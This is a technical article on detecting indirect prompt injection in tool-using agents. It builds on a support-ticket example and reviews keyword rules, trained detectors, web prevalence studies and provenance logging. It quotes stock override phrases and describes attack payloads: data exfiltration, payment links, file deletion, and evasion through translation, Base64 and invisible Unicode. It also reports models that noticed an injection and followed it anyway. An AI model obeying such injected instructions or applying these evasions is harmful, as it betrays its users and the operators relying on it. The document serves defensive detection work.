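# Detecting indirect prompt injection by combining source trust, instruction-like content and denied tool requests

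## What indirect prompt injection is and what a detector can observe

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions placed in content that an AI agent reads make the agent act against its user's request or do something the user didn't ask for. An agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as a mail client, a browser or a database query, and reading the text or data they return, called the tool output. An attacker who can write into that output can try to steer the agent. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page, an email or a support ticket and waits for somebody else's agent to fetch it, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types them to the model. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, traces the term to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues and notes that OWASP, a non-profit that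 ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first in its list for applications built on language models.

The attack works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. When a user asks for a summary of a page, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into a single input, and the model answers from all of it. A database can receive a query and its parameters separately, so that it never runs the parameters as code, but a language model has no such separation. Developers can wrap the page in markers and tell the model to treat the text between them as data, but the markers are text too, and the model follows them only as reliably as its training allows. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, attribute the weakness to the lack of a reliable way to separate instructions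 from data. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem one solves and then leaves behind. Because some injections may still get through, it makes sense to watch for them.

### Two tickets in a support queue

Suppose an employee at an online shop asks an agent to summarise today's support tickets. The agent can read tickets, look up customers and send email. A policy layer, which is software between the model and its tools, allows each tool request, holds it for review or refuses it. One of its rules bars sending customer data outside the company.

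The writer of Ticket A mentions a quarterly audit and politely asks for the current customer list to be sent to an "audit" address at an outside domain. The ticket contains no trigger words, such as "ignore" or "override", which are common in known attacks but also occur in harmless text. The agent requests to send an email to that address with the list attached, and the policy layer refuses the request.

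In ticket B, a customer who has changed her mind writes "ignore my previous message and cancel the order". She believes she is writing to the shop's staff, and the agent lists her message as a cancellation in the summary.

Customer-support agents are a realistic target for indirect prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found on the web by intended victim, and support agents were the main targets of prompts that try to extract data or run commands. These agents often connect to user records, internal interfaces and payment systems, so even a rare injection can matter.

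Ticket A goes through five steps on its way to doing damage, and an engineer can record something different at each.

When a ticket arrives, the ticket system can store its channel, the sender's account and the time. That is enough to attach a source label, which records where the text came from and how far to trust that origin. A public ticket form is an untrusted source because people with no authority to instruct the agent can write into it. Verifying a customer's login doesn't change this, because customers have no authority to direct the shop's agent even when their identity is known.

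*Reading.* The agent calls its ticket tool and the text enters the model's input. The text to record is what the model received, which may differ from the text in storage. Andrews gives the example of web servers, which send header lines with each page that browsers never display. These lines reach the model only if the fetching tool passes them on. If the tool removes an injection, the agent has not read it.

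The agent requests a tool call to send the email. A log can record the tool's name, the recipient, the attachment and the request's position in the session, which is one run of the agent on one user's task. From these, an engineer can establish that the request came after ticket A and that the recipient's address appears in ticket A but not in the employee's request. The engineer cannot determine from the log why the model made the request. The order of events and the matching address are good circumstantial evidence, and usually the best available.

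The policy layer can record its decision and the rule behind it. A denied tool request is a call that the agent asked for and the policy layer refused.

*Effect.* The mail server's log confirms that no email leaves. The employee still receives a summary, which is also an effect, and a ticket could distort it without triggering any tool request.

A detector can observe from these records that the text came from an untrusted source, that it reads like an instruction, and that the agent then requested something its policy refused. Each of these three signals is weak evidence on its own. Every ticket in the queue has the same source label. Tickets A and B both contain instruction-like content, defined as text in a tool output that is meant to make its reader do something, however it is worded, because people write to support desks to get things done. A rule that looked for the word "ignore" would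 do worse, since it would flag B and pass A. A denied tool request may result from an agent's mistake, an overly strict rule or an employee asking for something forbidden, and an attack that uses only permitted tools never produces one.

All three signals appear together when text from an untrusted source contains an instruction to take an action, the agent then requests the same action, and the policy layer denies it. This combination has far fewer innocent explanations than any one of the signals, but they remain possible. If the agent had tried to cancel the order in ticket B and been refused, all three signals would have been present even though the customer was harmless. Andrews, whose employer sells runtime protection for agents, similarly recommends alerting on what the agent does after a fetch, based on her work on web pages.

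### Exposure, compliance and harm

"Detecting prompt injection" can mean detecting exposure, compliance or harm. Exposure means that the agent read an injected instruction, compliance means that it acted on that instruction, and harm means that the action damaged somebody. Ticket A led to exposure and compliance but not harm. The agent complied when it asked for the email, even though the request was refused, because the refusal came from outside the model.

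The harm an indirect prompt injection can cause depends largely on what the agent can do. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post from the security company Forcepoint, Sewani rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and an agent that can send email, run terminal commands or make payments as a high-impact target.

Models may follow only a small share of the injected instructions they read. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text, 1.1% when it was HTML or a snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% when it was the raw server response. Small models did worst, at 8% on plain text. The formats probably differ because markup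 shows that the text was hidden, while stripping the markup makes the injection look like ordinary prose. The figures for HTML and raw responses also somewhat understate compliance, because some models could not fit the long inputs, and 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw-response runs ended in errors.

Based on the plain-text figures, a perfect detector of exposure would raise about 25 alerts for every case in which a model followed the injected instructions. Some teams will want those alerts because a failed attack still shows that somebody is trying, but they will mostly be a burden to a team that wants to know which sessions went wrong.

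The 3.9% figure doesn't carry over to other settings. Gibney reports in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that a hidden payload took over an unguarded email summariser in every run of a Forcepoint laboratory test. Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against her own test headers. The models did not follow the headers by default, but they complied in seven of nine runs when the prompt asked them to follow the site's directions. Compliance depends on the payload, the model and how much authority the user's prompt gives to outside content, so a team has to measure it on its own agent.

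An agent that warns about an injection may still follow it. In six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German. A remark such as "this ticket appears to contain an injection" is therefore evidence that the agent was exposed to an injection, but does not show whether it complied.

A detector built on the three signals aims mainly at compliance, and at catching it where the policy layer has already prevented the harm.

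### Counting a detector's mistakes

Four numbers describe how well a detector does, and a small invented count is enough to define them. Say the shop's agent runs 1,000 sessions in a month, 10 of them contain an attack, and the detector produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks (10 in 1,000, or 1%). The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags (8 in 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags (20 in 990, or about 2%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks (8 in 28, or about 29%).

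About seven alerts in ten are false here, even with a false-positive rate of 2%, because harmless sessions far outnumber attacks. These numbers also depend on how "attack" is defined. If the 10 attacks are exposures and the agent complied in only one of them, a team trying to detect compliance has a base rate of 0.1%, which makes detection harder.

### How often injections turn up

Researchers have mostly counted indirect prompt injections on the public web, using sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google's threat intelligence staff searched the archive for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini, the company's model, to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Much of what they found was fairly mild: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and text meant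 to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's machine. Google judged these to be unsophisticated.

Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute count, so the figure shows that the category grew but gives little indication of how many cases there were. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would produce the same percentage as a rise from 25,000 to 33,000.

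Google reports a trend, and Forcepoint's April 2026 post adds individual cases. In it, Sewani describes ten payloads on live sites, all found through phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "if you are an LLM". One, in an HTML comment, asked for a secret API key. Another supplied a PayPal link, a sum of $5,000 and the steps for confirming the payment, and a third contained a command for deleting what looks like a backup directory. Others seem less serious. One told the model to write a poem about corn, which Sewani classes as part of a denial-of-service attack but which may as easily be a site owner's joke. Another told it to repeat the word "cows" throughout the summary. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but documents no agent that took one. The post is therefore good evidence that such text exists on live pages, but only weak evidence of harm.

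Khodayari and colleagues give an absolute count, which Google did not. In 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 crawl, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Those pages belonged to 285 hosts. They then added injections found through two search engines for internet-connected servers and sorted all 15,387 by purpose. The largest group, 8,469, was meant to make the model produce garbage. About 4,000 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from automated reuse, 157 were meant to inject commands, and 13 targeted data.

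Later counts cover other kinds of content. Andrews read the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl and found 7,959 sites sending headers addressed to AI systems. Thirty of those sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of the 30 were pranks. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners use to provide information for language models, and mentions "a few" with injections. Neither count repeats Google's measurement, so neither shows whether the rise Google found has continued. New cases keep appearing. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments.

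The rate can be much higher where writers have a motive and expect a machine to read their text. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study of 196,682 résumés, of which roughly 1% contained hidden injections. That is more than a thousand times the share of web pages that Khodayari and colleagues found, though the two studies will have counted differently. An engineer who uses the web's base rate for a résumé screener or support queue could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

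The web counts would also miss ticket A, because Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all started from known phrases, and ticket A contains none of them. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, where support agents do much of their work. A hostile site can also show its injection only to AI agents, which requires first identifying them. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot. The published figures are best read as a minimum for crude injections on open pages, and they give almost no indication of how many polite ones are in private inboxes.

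## Why keyword matching raises false alarms and misses attacks

The easiest way to look for instruction-like content is to search tool outputs for phrases found in known attacks. Any log system can run this search, and analysts can see at once which words triggered an alert. Security companies publish ready-made rules for this.

Splunk's rule *MCP Prompt Injection* searches the logs of agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Every hour, it checks inbound messages for seven exact phrases, including "ignore previous instructions", "system prompt override" and "new directive", and a single match triggers an alert. Splunk ships the rule switched off, with an empty filter where teams can list their own harmless patterns. It warns of false alarms from security staff testing their defences, training material about prompt injection, the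 code of injection detectors, and conversations in which people quote an attack they saw elsewhere.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High Risk Filesystem or Execution Tool Invocation* covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. It converts each prompt to lower case and searches it for 23 strings from command-line work, such as "powershell", "subprocess" and "curl". None is an injection phrase, because the rule is meant to catch prompts that push a model towards running commands, whatever the cause. Despite its title, the rule checks the prompt, not the tool call, so a match shows only that the prompt mentioned a command. Elastic rates every match as high severity, although it warns that coding assistants often carry shell commands in their prompt templates and that tools for analysing scripts will also match.

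### The two tickets under a keyword rule

Neither ticket from the shop's queue matches either rule as published. In ticket B, the customer writes "ignore my previous message", but Splunk's phrase is "ignore previous instructions", so an exact search finds no match. Exact searches miss real injections for the same reason. Khodayari and colleagues list the ten templates they found on the most web pages, and none contains any of Splunk's seven phrases. Seven of the templates open with "ignore all previous instructions", and the extra "all" is enough to prevent a match.

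An engineer who notices this will probably loosen the rule, for example to flag any text in which "ignore" appears near "previous". The looser rule catches those seven templates, but it also flags the harmless ticket B and still misses ticket A, which has no trigger words. To catch ticket A by keyword, the engineer would have to add words such as "send", "customer" or "audit", which are common in support tickets.

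The number of false alarms a phrase list raises depends a lot on where it runs. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections among 27,860 matches, a precision of 43%. That figure is a little generous because they accepted every match in a response header as real, reasoning that such phrases don't normally appear there. Without the 5,408 header matches, the precision is about 30%.

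A similar list did far worse on GitHub. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases. They removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by a repository's owner, then read the remaining 123 candidates. They found that 116 were false positives, a precision of just under 6%. Ordinary English such as "return exactly" accounted for 53 of these, vulnerability reports and security discussions for 29, and tests of injection detectors and similar filters for 12. The rest were notices against AI, checklists and games. Nakibly and Babo then gave up on keywords and searched instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents.

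A shop's support queue will contain few vulnerability reports but many messages from customers asking staff to disregard, cancel or override something, so neither 43% nor 6% is a safe estimate for it.

### A scan that found attacks in the word "redundant"

A phrase list can also fail because of how it matches text. *The Substring Trap*, a web page by one developer, describes a scan of 207,391 posts on social networks whose users are AI agents. The scanner searched for 56 keywords that an attacker might write to a model and reported matches in 9.87% of the posts.

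The scanner matched substrings, so it accepted a keyword anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. The keyword "DAN", the name of a well-known prompt for getting a model to ignore its rules, had 7,706 hits, nearly all inside words such as "redundant", "dance" and "dangerous". Eight short keywords produced about three-quarters of all findings. The corrected scanner accepts a keyword only when there is no letter, digit or underscore directly before or after it, and it matches some keywords only in capitals. On the same posts, with the same 56 keywords, the rate fell to 1.48%.

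The first figure, 9.87%, was too high, but how much too high is less certain. The developer lists 10,176 false matches. Adding the roughly 3,070 posts that still matched after the correction gives only about 6.4% of the posts. The first figure looked plausible and the code ran without errors, so the same bug could go unnoticed in a production rule for a long time.

Elastic's rule has the same weakness because it allows any characters before and after each string. One string, "nc -e", can open a remote shell, but it also appears in "rsync -e ssh", a common command for copying files. Another, "ncat" followed by a space, appears in "use concat to join two columns".

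Even the corrected figure of 1.48% is only the share of posts that match a keyword. A post that quotes an injection to warn about it matches the same keyword as a post that attempts one, and nobody had read and labelled a sample to find out how many posts were of each kind. The true rate could fall outside the developer's bounds, which are 1.48% and 0.083%, the share of posts that matched high-confidence phrases. It could be above 1.48% if enough attacks use none of the 56 keywords, and below 0.083% if most of the high-confidence matches (about 170 posts) are quotations.

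### Trained detectors can learn the same fault

A model trained on labelled examples often learns which words attacks contain rather than what makes a text an attack, because the words are easier to learn and work well on the training data.

The effect is easiest to see in a simple detector that adds up a learned weight for each word. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), such a detector had large weights on "tool", "system", "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". It assigned a 0.72 probability of injection to a question about why a certain phrase is risky, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Researchers can't inspect larger neural networks this way, so they test them with harmless sentences full of trigger words.

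Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the best-known test of this kind, NotInject. They compared how often words occur in attack data and in harmless data, kept those that were much commoner in attacks, and had a language model and three security specialists weed out the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words: 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, or 339 in all. People checked them by hand. Li and Liu ran existing detectors on these sentences, on ordinary harmless text and on attacks:

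| Detector | Flagged: harmless, with trigger words | Flagged: ordinary harmless text | Flagged: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| LlamaGuard3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

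PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops did very badly in the first column, but they also flagged around two-thirds or more of ordinary harmless text, so trigger words explain only part of their poor results. ProtectAIv2 shows the effect of trigger words more clearly, because its false-positive rate tripled when they appeared. It classed a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning as an injection, and Li and Liu found that most of the model's attention fell on the word "ignore".

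Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, on extra harmless sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote around trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote sentences for NotInject in much the same way, so this training probably inflates InjecGuard's score on NotInject. Such sentences are hard negatives, harmless examples chosen because they resemble attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector can look strong without hard negatives and still block realistic requests.

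NotInject is a limited guide to agents because its sentences are short, machine-written and more like questions to a chatbot than emails or database records. Li and Liu themselves think it may understate the problem in specialised fields such as medicine and finance.

Newer systems do better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) reports false-positive rates of 0 to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite Guardian, rising with the number of trigger words. The paper's own model flagged none of the sentences. But all three are filters for harmful content, and a filter that isn't built to detect injections can easily let through a harmless sentence about ignoring something. In 2024, LlamaGuard3 had an almost perfect score but caught only 28% of the attacks.

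Hand-written patterns can also do well on NotInject if they are strict enough. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detection engine that includes fixed patterns and flagged only 3 of the 339 sentences. The count rose to 13 when its developers added a looser detector that treats synonyms alike, because the new detector flagged harmless requests to show someone the instructions for something as attempts to extract a system prompt. The engineer who loosened Splunk's rule for the shop also accepted more false alarms in order to catch more attacks.

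### How much a trigger word adds

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary harmless prompts with the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words each. ProtectAIv2 flagged 13.8% of the ordinary prompts and 53.9% of the NotInject sentences, and LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% and 58.5%. No other system rose by more than 22 percentage points, and PromptGuard2, whose predecessor flagged nearly everything in 2024, rose only from 7.4% to 11.5%. The paper claims that inserting a single trigger token (a word or piece of a word) raises refusals of harmless prompts, including detector verdicts of "unsafe", by 40 to 50%, which is more than these results support. The two sets also differ in more than their trigger words. The design calls for a control that replaces the trigger word with a neutral technical term, but Li and colleagues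 give no figures for it.

They also ran a better test, in which they deleted the trigger words from the same sentences and scored them again:

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for 30 points in ProtectAIv2 and about 11 points or fewer in the others. Even the smaller effect is a real bias, and it explains most of PromptGuard2's false alarms. But something else in these sentences triggers LakeraGuard.

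LakeraGuard's results also conflict with those from 2024, when it flagged 42 of the 339 sentences (12.4%). Even if all 42 had been in the three-word group, they would have made up 37% of it, not 58.5%. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, and it or its settings may have changed between the two tests. A team that buys a detector should therefore remeasure its false-positive rate periodically.

Some defences train the agent's own model to disregard injected instructions, but the model can also learn the bias this way. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless passages of technical documentation containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". Llama 3 refused none of the passages without defence training, 43 with StruQ and 15 with SecAlign. A Mistral model with SecAlign refused 22.

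On Llama 3, SecAlign refused 1 of 30 passages that used the trigger word in general technical text, and 14 of 31 when the passage was also about security. This suggests that SecAlign had learned to respond to the trigger word and topic together, which is subtler than matching a keyword but still a poor way to identify intent.

The test shows that a trigger word can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless passage, but its figures are not general false-positive rates. Li and Zhao picked the 61 passages from a larger trial because defended models had refused them and undefended ones had not, so the zero for untrained Llama 3 follows from the selection. The models are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

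### Which attacks get through

An attacker can paraphrase an instruction to drop one task and take up another in many ways, and a phrase list contains only those that somebody has thought of. Khodayari and colleagues generated 3,963 phrases by taking known patterns and swapping in other verbs and nouns. This method covers an injection that says "commands" instead of "instructions", but not one with a different sentence structure.

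Splunk's seven phrases are all in English, so an attacker can avoid them by translating the instruction into a language such as Polish or Korean, which a language model will usually still understand. Nakibly and Babo mention this gap but don't measure it. An engineer could translate the list, but each language has its own paraphrases that the list would miss and its own harmless uses that would raise false alarms.

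An attacker can hide keywords by encoding text in a form such as Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that contains none of the original words. Many models can decode it. Nakibly and Babo also describe invisible Unicode characters. Some can spell out a whole message that a person never sees, while others split a word so that a search misses it. An engineer can partly address this by decoding the text and stripping these characters before matching.

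Li and Zhao's tests suggest that trained defences share this weakness. Llama 3 with SecAlign missed 81% of the encoded attacks, while Llama 3 without it missed 14%. However, Li and Zhao chose more than half of their 289 attacks because the untrained model had refused them and a defended one had complied, so the gap is much wider than it would be on a random sample.

Requests that look like normal business, such as Ticket A, are the hardest for a keyword rule to catch because they contain nothing unusual to match. In one of Li and Zhao's examples, a request presented as part of routine quality testing asks for the deletion of a user account. Llama 3 without StruQ training refused for lack of authorisation, but the StruQ version called the deletion tool. Meta's own version of SecAlign showed the sharpest contrast. It let through 2.8% of the attacks that told it to drop its constraints, which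 tend to contain trigger words, and 53.4% of plain requests without such words. Most of these attacks came as direct prompts rather than through tool outputs, so the rates may differ for an agent reading its mail.

Attackers can also use their target's vocabulary. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in GitHub issues and pull requests, and about one in five named real tools or output fields of the targeted agent. The names of a team's own tools make poor keywords because they appear throughout the team's legitimate text.

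### Where keywords still help

Keyword matching is hard to beat as a first pass when there is too much text for other methods to process. Khodayari and colleagues considered trained detectors for their 1.2 billion web pages but rejected them as too expensive. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which searches for thousands of phrases in a single pass, so the time grows with the length of the text and hardly at all with the number of phrases. The search left 31,206 candidates across all their sources, few enough for two reviewers to work through, partly by labelling similar cases in groups. However, anything the phrases miss is never examined. A support desk with a few thousand tickets a day can usually avoid this by scoring every ticket with a better detector and using keyword matches to decide which ones an analyst reads first.

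Keyword search also works well for finding a known payload. Attackers and pranksters copy from one another, and 54 templates made up 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. Because they found those injections by searching for phrases, original wording is surely more common than this suggests, but a simple search still finds the copies. The most useful search terms are often strings specific to an attack rather than trigger words. Once the shop knows about ticket A, it can search every past ticket for the outside "audit" address, which has almost no innocent reason to appear twice. Splunk's rule can serve the same purpose if a team replaces the seven phrases with strings from attacks on its own systems.

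Finally, a match can be one weak input to a score. Suppose that "ignore" appears in 20% of attacks on the shop's agent and in 5% of harmless sessions. In a month with 10 attacks and 990 harmless sessions, the word would appear in about 2 attacks and 50 harmless sessions, so a match raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 4%. That is far too low for an alert, but the match is still some evidence and can be useful when the session also contains a denied tool request.

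## Logging the session and labelling where each text came from

A detector can combine the three signals only if the log connects them. If an agent read an untrusted ticket and the policy layer refused an email on the same day, an engineer has to establish that both happened in the same session, in that order, and that the email's recipient came from the ticket.

### The records a detector needs

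The log needs the user's request, each tool output as the model received it with a label for its source, each tool request with its arguments, and the policy layer's decision with its reason. Every record also needs a session ID, a sequence number and, if it answers another record, that record's number. Timestamps alone can't reliably match answers to requests, because an agent can send several requests at once and receive the answers in a different order.

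An invented log of the session with ticket A could look like this:

| No. | Record | Content | Source label | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request | Summarise today's support tickets | User input | |
| 2 | Tool request | read_tickets; date: today | | |
| 3 | Policy decision | Allowed; rule: staff may read tickets | | 2 |
| 4 | Tool output | Full text of ticket A; channel: public form; sender's account | Untrusted tool output | 2 |
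| 5 | Tool output | Full text of ticket B; channel: public form; sender's account | Untrusted tool output | 2 |
| 6 | Tool request | send_email; to: the outside "audit" address; attachment: customer list | | |
| 7 | Policy decision | Refused; rule: no customer data outside the company | | 6 |

Record 7 names the rule as well as the outcome, so that an analyst can tell this refusal from one over a malformed address.

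The system prompt, the tool descriptions, and the model's version and settings belong in the log because the model reads the tool descriptions too, and because nobody can rerun a suspicious step without them. They stay the same for thousands of sessions, so the log can store each of them once and refer to it by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a policy layer called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), whose audit log covers the second half of this list. For every call, allowed or refused, ARM stores the tool's name, the arguments, the decision, the reason and the result of each check. It keeps the returned data in a graph that links each output to the call that produced it and to the later calls that used it.

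Each entry in ARM's audit log also contains a hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the chain, so a copy of the newest hash should be kept somewhere the agent's servers can't write to. Few teams seem to take these precautions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on agent logs and related subjects and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering.

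### What existing standards record

Wang and colleagues name a unified format for agent logs as an open problem, and the standards that exist leave gaps that matter here.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording the steps a program takes, has conventions for generative AI. The versions published in 2025 define fields for the model, the tool's name, each tool call and the conversation. Message text, tool arguments and tool results are optional, and an engineer has to switch them on. The conventions have no standard field for how far to trust a piece of text or for a policy decision, so a team has to add its own. The conventions were still changing, so it helps to check the current version before inventing field names.

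MCP, the protocol whose logs Splunk's rule searches, mainly defines the messages between an agent and its tools. Recording this traffic captures each call's tool name, arguments and result, with an identifier that links the call to its result. Tool servers can also send log messages, but each server's author decides what goes into them. The recorded traffic doesn't normally include the employee's request or show how text was trimmed before it reached the model. MCP's closest equivalent to a source label is an optional hint that a tool deals with the outside world, but the hint covers the whole tool and the server's owner writes it.

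Logs kept on the tool server may miss refused calls, which is the most serious gap for this detector. ARM sits between the agent and the servers and doesn't forward calls it refuses, so a log on the mail server would contain no trace of the email in ticket A's session. The engineer therefore has to log at the policy layer.

### Privacy and retention

These records contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and sometimes passwords that people paste into tickets. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing among the open problems, so there is no settled practice to follow.

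A team can reasonably store the texts separately from the main log. The log holds the order of events, the labels, the decisions and a hash of each text, and the team might keep it for a year. Few people can open the store that holds the texts, and it deletes them after some weeks. A chain like ARM's remains valid after the deletion as long as it covers the hash of each text rather than the text itself.

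After deletion, the shop can no longer search old tickets for ticket A's "audit" address. It can partly get around this by keeping keyed hashes of addresses, links and account numbers for longer. These hashes depend on a secret key, so a thief who has only the log can't hash a list of likely addresses and compare, but an analyst with the key can check for a known one. Privacy law may still treat the hashes as personal data. Deletion also makes it impossible to rerun an old step, so the team should save the texts of any session that raised an alert before those texts expire.

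### Who can write to the source

A source label should depend on who can write to the source, regardless of who owns the system. The shop runs its own mail server, but anyone can send text to its mailboxes. Outsiders can also write to a calendar that accepts external invitations, a database in which customers type delivery notes, and a shared document with a guest editor.

In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) trust the tools an email agent uses to fetch contacts and drafts, because the mail client manages that data, and distrust the tools that fetch messages and attachments. Chinaei, however, marks the email address in an example contact record as untrusted because an outsider supplied it. Both can be right, because some mail clients add contacts automatically from incoming messages, which in effect lets strangers write into the address book, while others let only the user add them.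 Drafts are doubtful too, since the agent may have written one from a stranger's email. The label has to depend on how each field gets its content, which is hard to tell from the tool's name.

Chinaei orders all the text an agent reads into five levels, from the least to the most trusted:

1. tool descriptions
2. untrusted tool output, such as a ticket or a web page
3. trusted tool output, such as an order total that the shop's own software calculated
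4. user input
5. system instructions, which the agent's operator writes

Tool descriptions get the lowest trust level because, under MCP, whoever runs a tool server writes them and can change them after a team has approved the tool. ARM therefore stores a hash of each tool's input schema at first use and refuses later calls if the schema has changed, although this can't help if the tool was hostile from the start. The lowest level seems too harsh for tools that the shop wrote itself, but the difference between levels 1 and 2 rarely matters because ARM requires at least level 3 by default.

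User input can also contain a stranger's text, such as a customer's email that an employee pastes into a request. If the interface can tell pasted or attached text from typed text, the log should label them separately.

Data that comes from several sources takes the lowest level among them. In Chinaei's notation,

MinTrust(v) = min τ(u), taken over all data u that v depends on, directly or indirectly,

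where v is a tool request or a piece of data and τ(u) is the level of u.

Suppose the shop's database returns a customer record with four fields. The shop's software writes the customer number and the order total, which are level 3, and the customer types the name and the delivery note, which are level 2. An employee asks the agent to email the warehouse about the order. If the agent uses only the employee's words, which are level 4, and the order total, the email's level is min(4, 3) = 3, which meets ARM's threshold. If it adds the delivery note, the level falls to min(4, 3, 2) = 2, and ARM blocks the email. If the whole record had a single label, the email would be level 2 in both cases, and ARM would block it even without the delivery note.

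The rule works only if the log lists every source. ARM gives a request with no recorded data sources the highest trust level, the same as system instructions, so a missing record makes a request look more trustworthy than it is. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a source they can't resolve as unknown rather than trusted, which is the safer default.

A low trust level is also common in harmless work. In one of Chinaei's three test attacks, the agent reads an email asking for a $50,000 transfer, reformats it with another tool and tries to send the result to the company's finance department. ARM traces the text back to the untrusted email and blocks the message. If an employee genuinely asked the agent to summarise an email for the finance department, ARM would block that message for the same reason. Chinaei built the three scenarios by hand to isolate the labels' effect, and reports neither a false-positive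 rate nor a large test with a live model. ARM's checks took less than a millisecond, so the rule's main drawback would be the legitimate work it blocks.

### How finely to label

A team can attach labels to a whole session, a document, a field or a single argument of a tool request. Suppose the employee had also asked for the summary by email, so that the agent makes two requests to send mail:

| Label attached to | Summary to the employee | Customer list to the "audit" address |
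|---|---|---|
| Session | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Document | Untrusted: tickets A and B | Untrusted: ticket A |
| Field | Untrusted: message text of tickets A and B | Untrusted: message text of ticket A |
| Argument | Recipient from the employee, body from the tickets | Recipient from ticket A |

Session labels are easy to build. Once the agent has read anything untrusted, everything it does afterwards is labelled untrusted. A support agent reads a ticket in nearly every session, so nearly every request gets the same label, which then carries almost no information. Session labels can still be useful for an agent that seldom reads outside text.

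With document labels, an analyst can at least see which ticket to open. Field labels help with structured data such as the customer record, but someone has to assign them. Chinaei points out that a field without its own label inherits the record's label, so a team that doesn't assign field labels ends up with document labels.

Only the argument labels clearly separate the two emails, because what matters about an email is mostly who receives it. The labels also help when the same person's address is the proper recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in another, as in an example from Sequeira and Iqbal. A list of approved recipients has to either include that address or leave it out, but the labels record where the address came from in each case.

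Sequeira and Iqbal record each argument's name, its value, the sources it came from, and whether the model copied, derived or generated it. The sources are hard to record because other software can't trace how the model gets from a ticket to an argument. They therefore use extra instructions in the system prompt and extra fields in each tool's schema to make the model state its sources with every call. Their software strips those fields before the tool runs. As they acknowledge, a model under an attacker's influence may name the wrong source. The log should therefore record whether software observed a link or the model reported it.

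Fine-grained labels are also easy to lose. ARM can follow text through a formatting tool because both the tool's input and its output pass through ARM. But when the model summarises ten tickets, it writes new text, and nothing outside the model shows which sentence came from which ticket. The cautious choice is to give the summary the lowest trust level of anything in the model's input, but this has the same drawbacks as using one label for the whole session.

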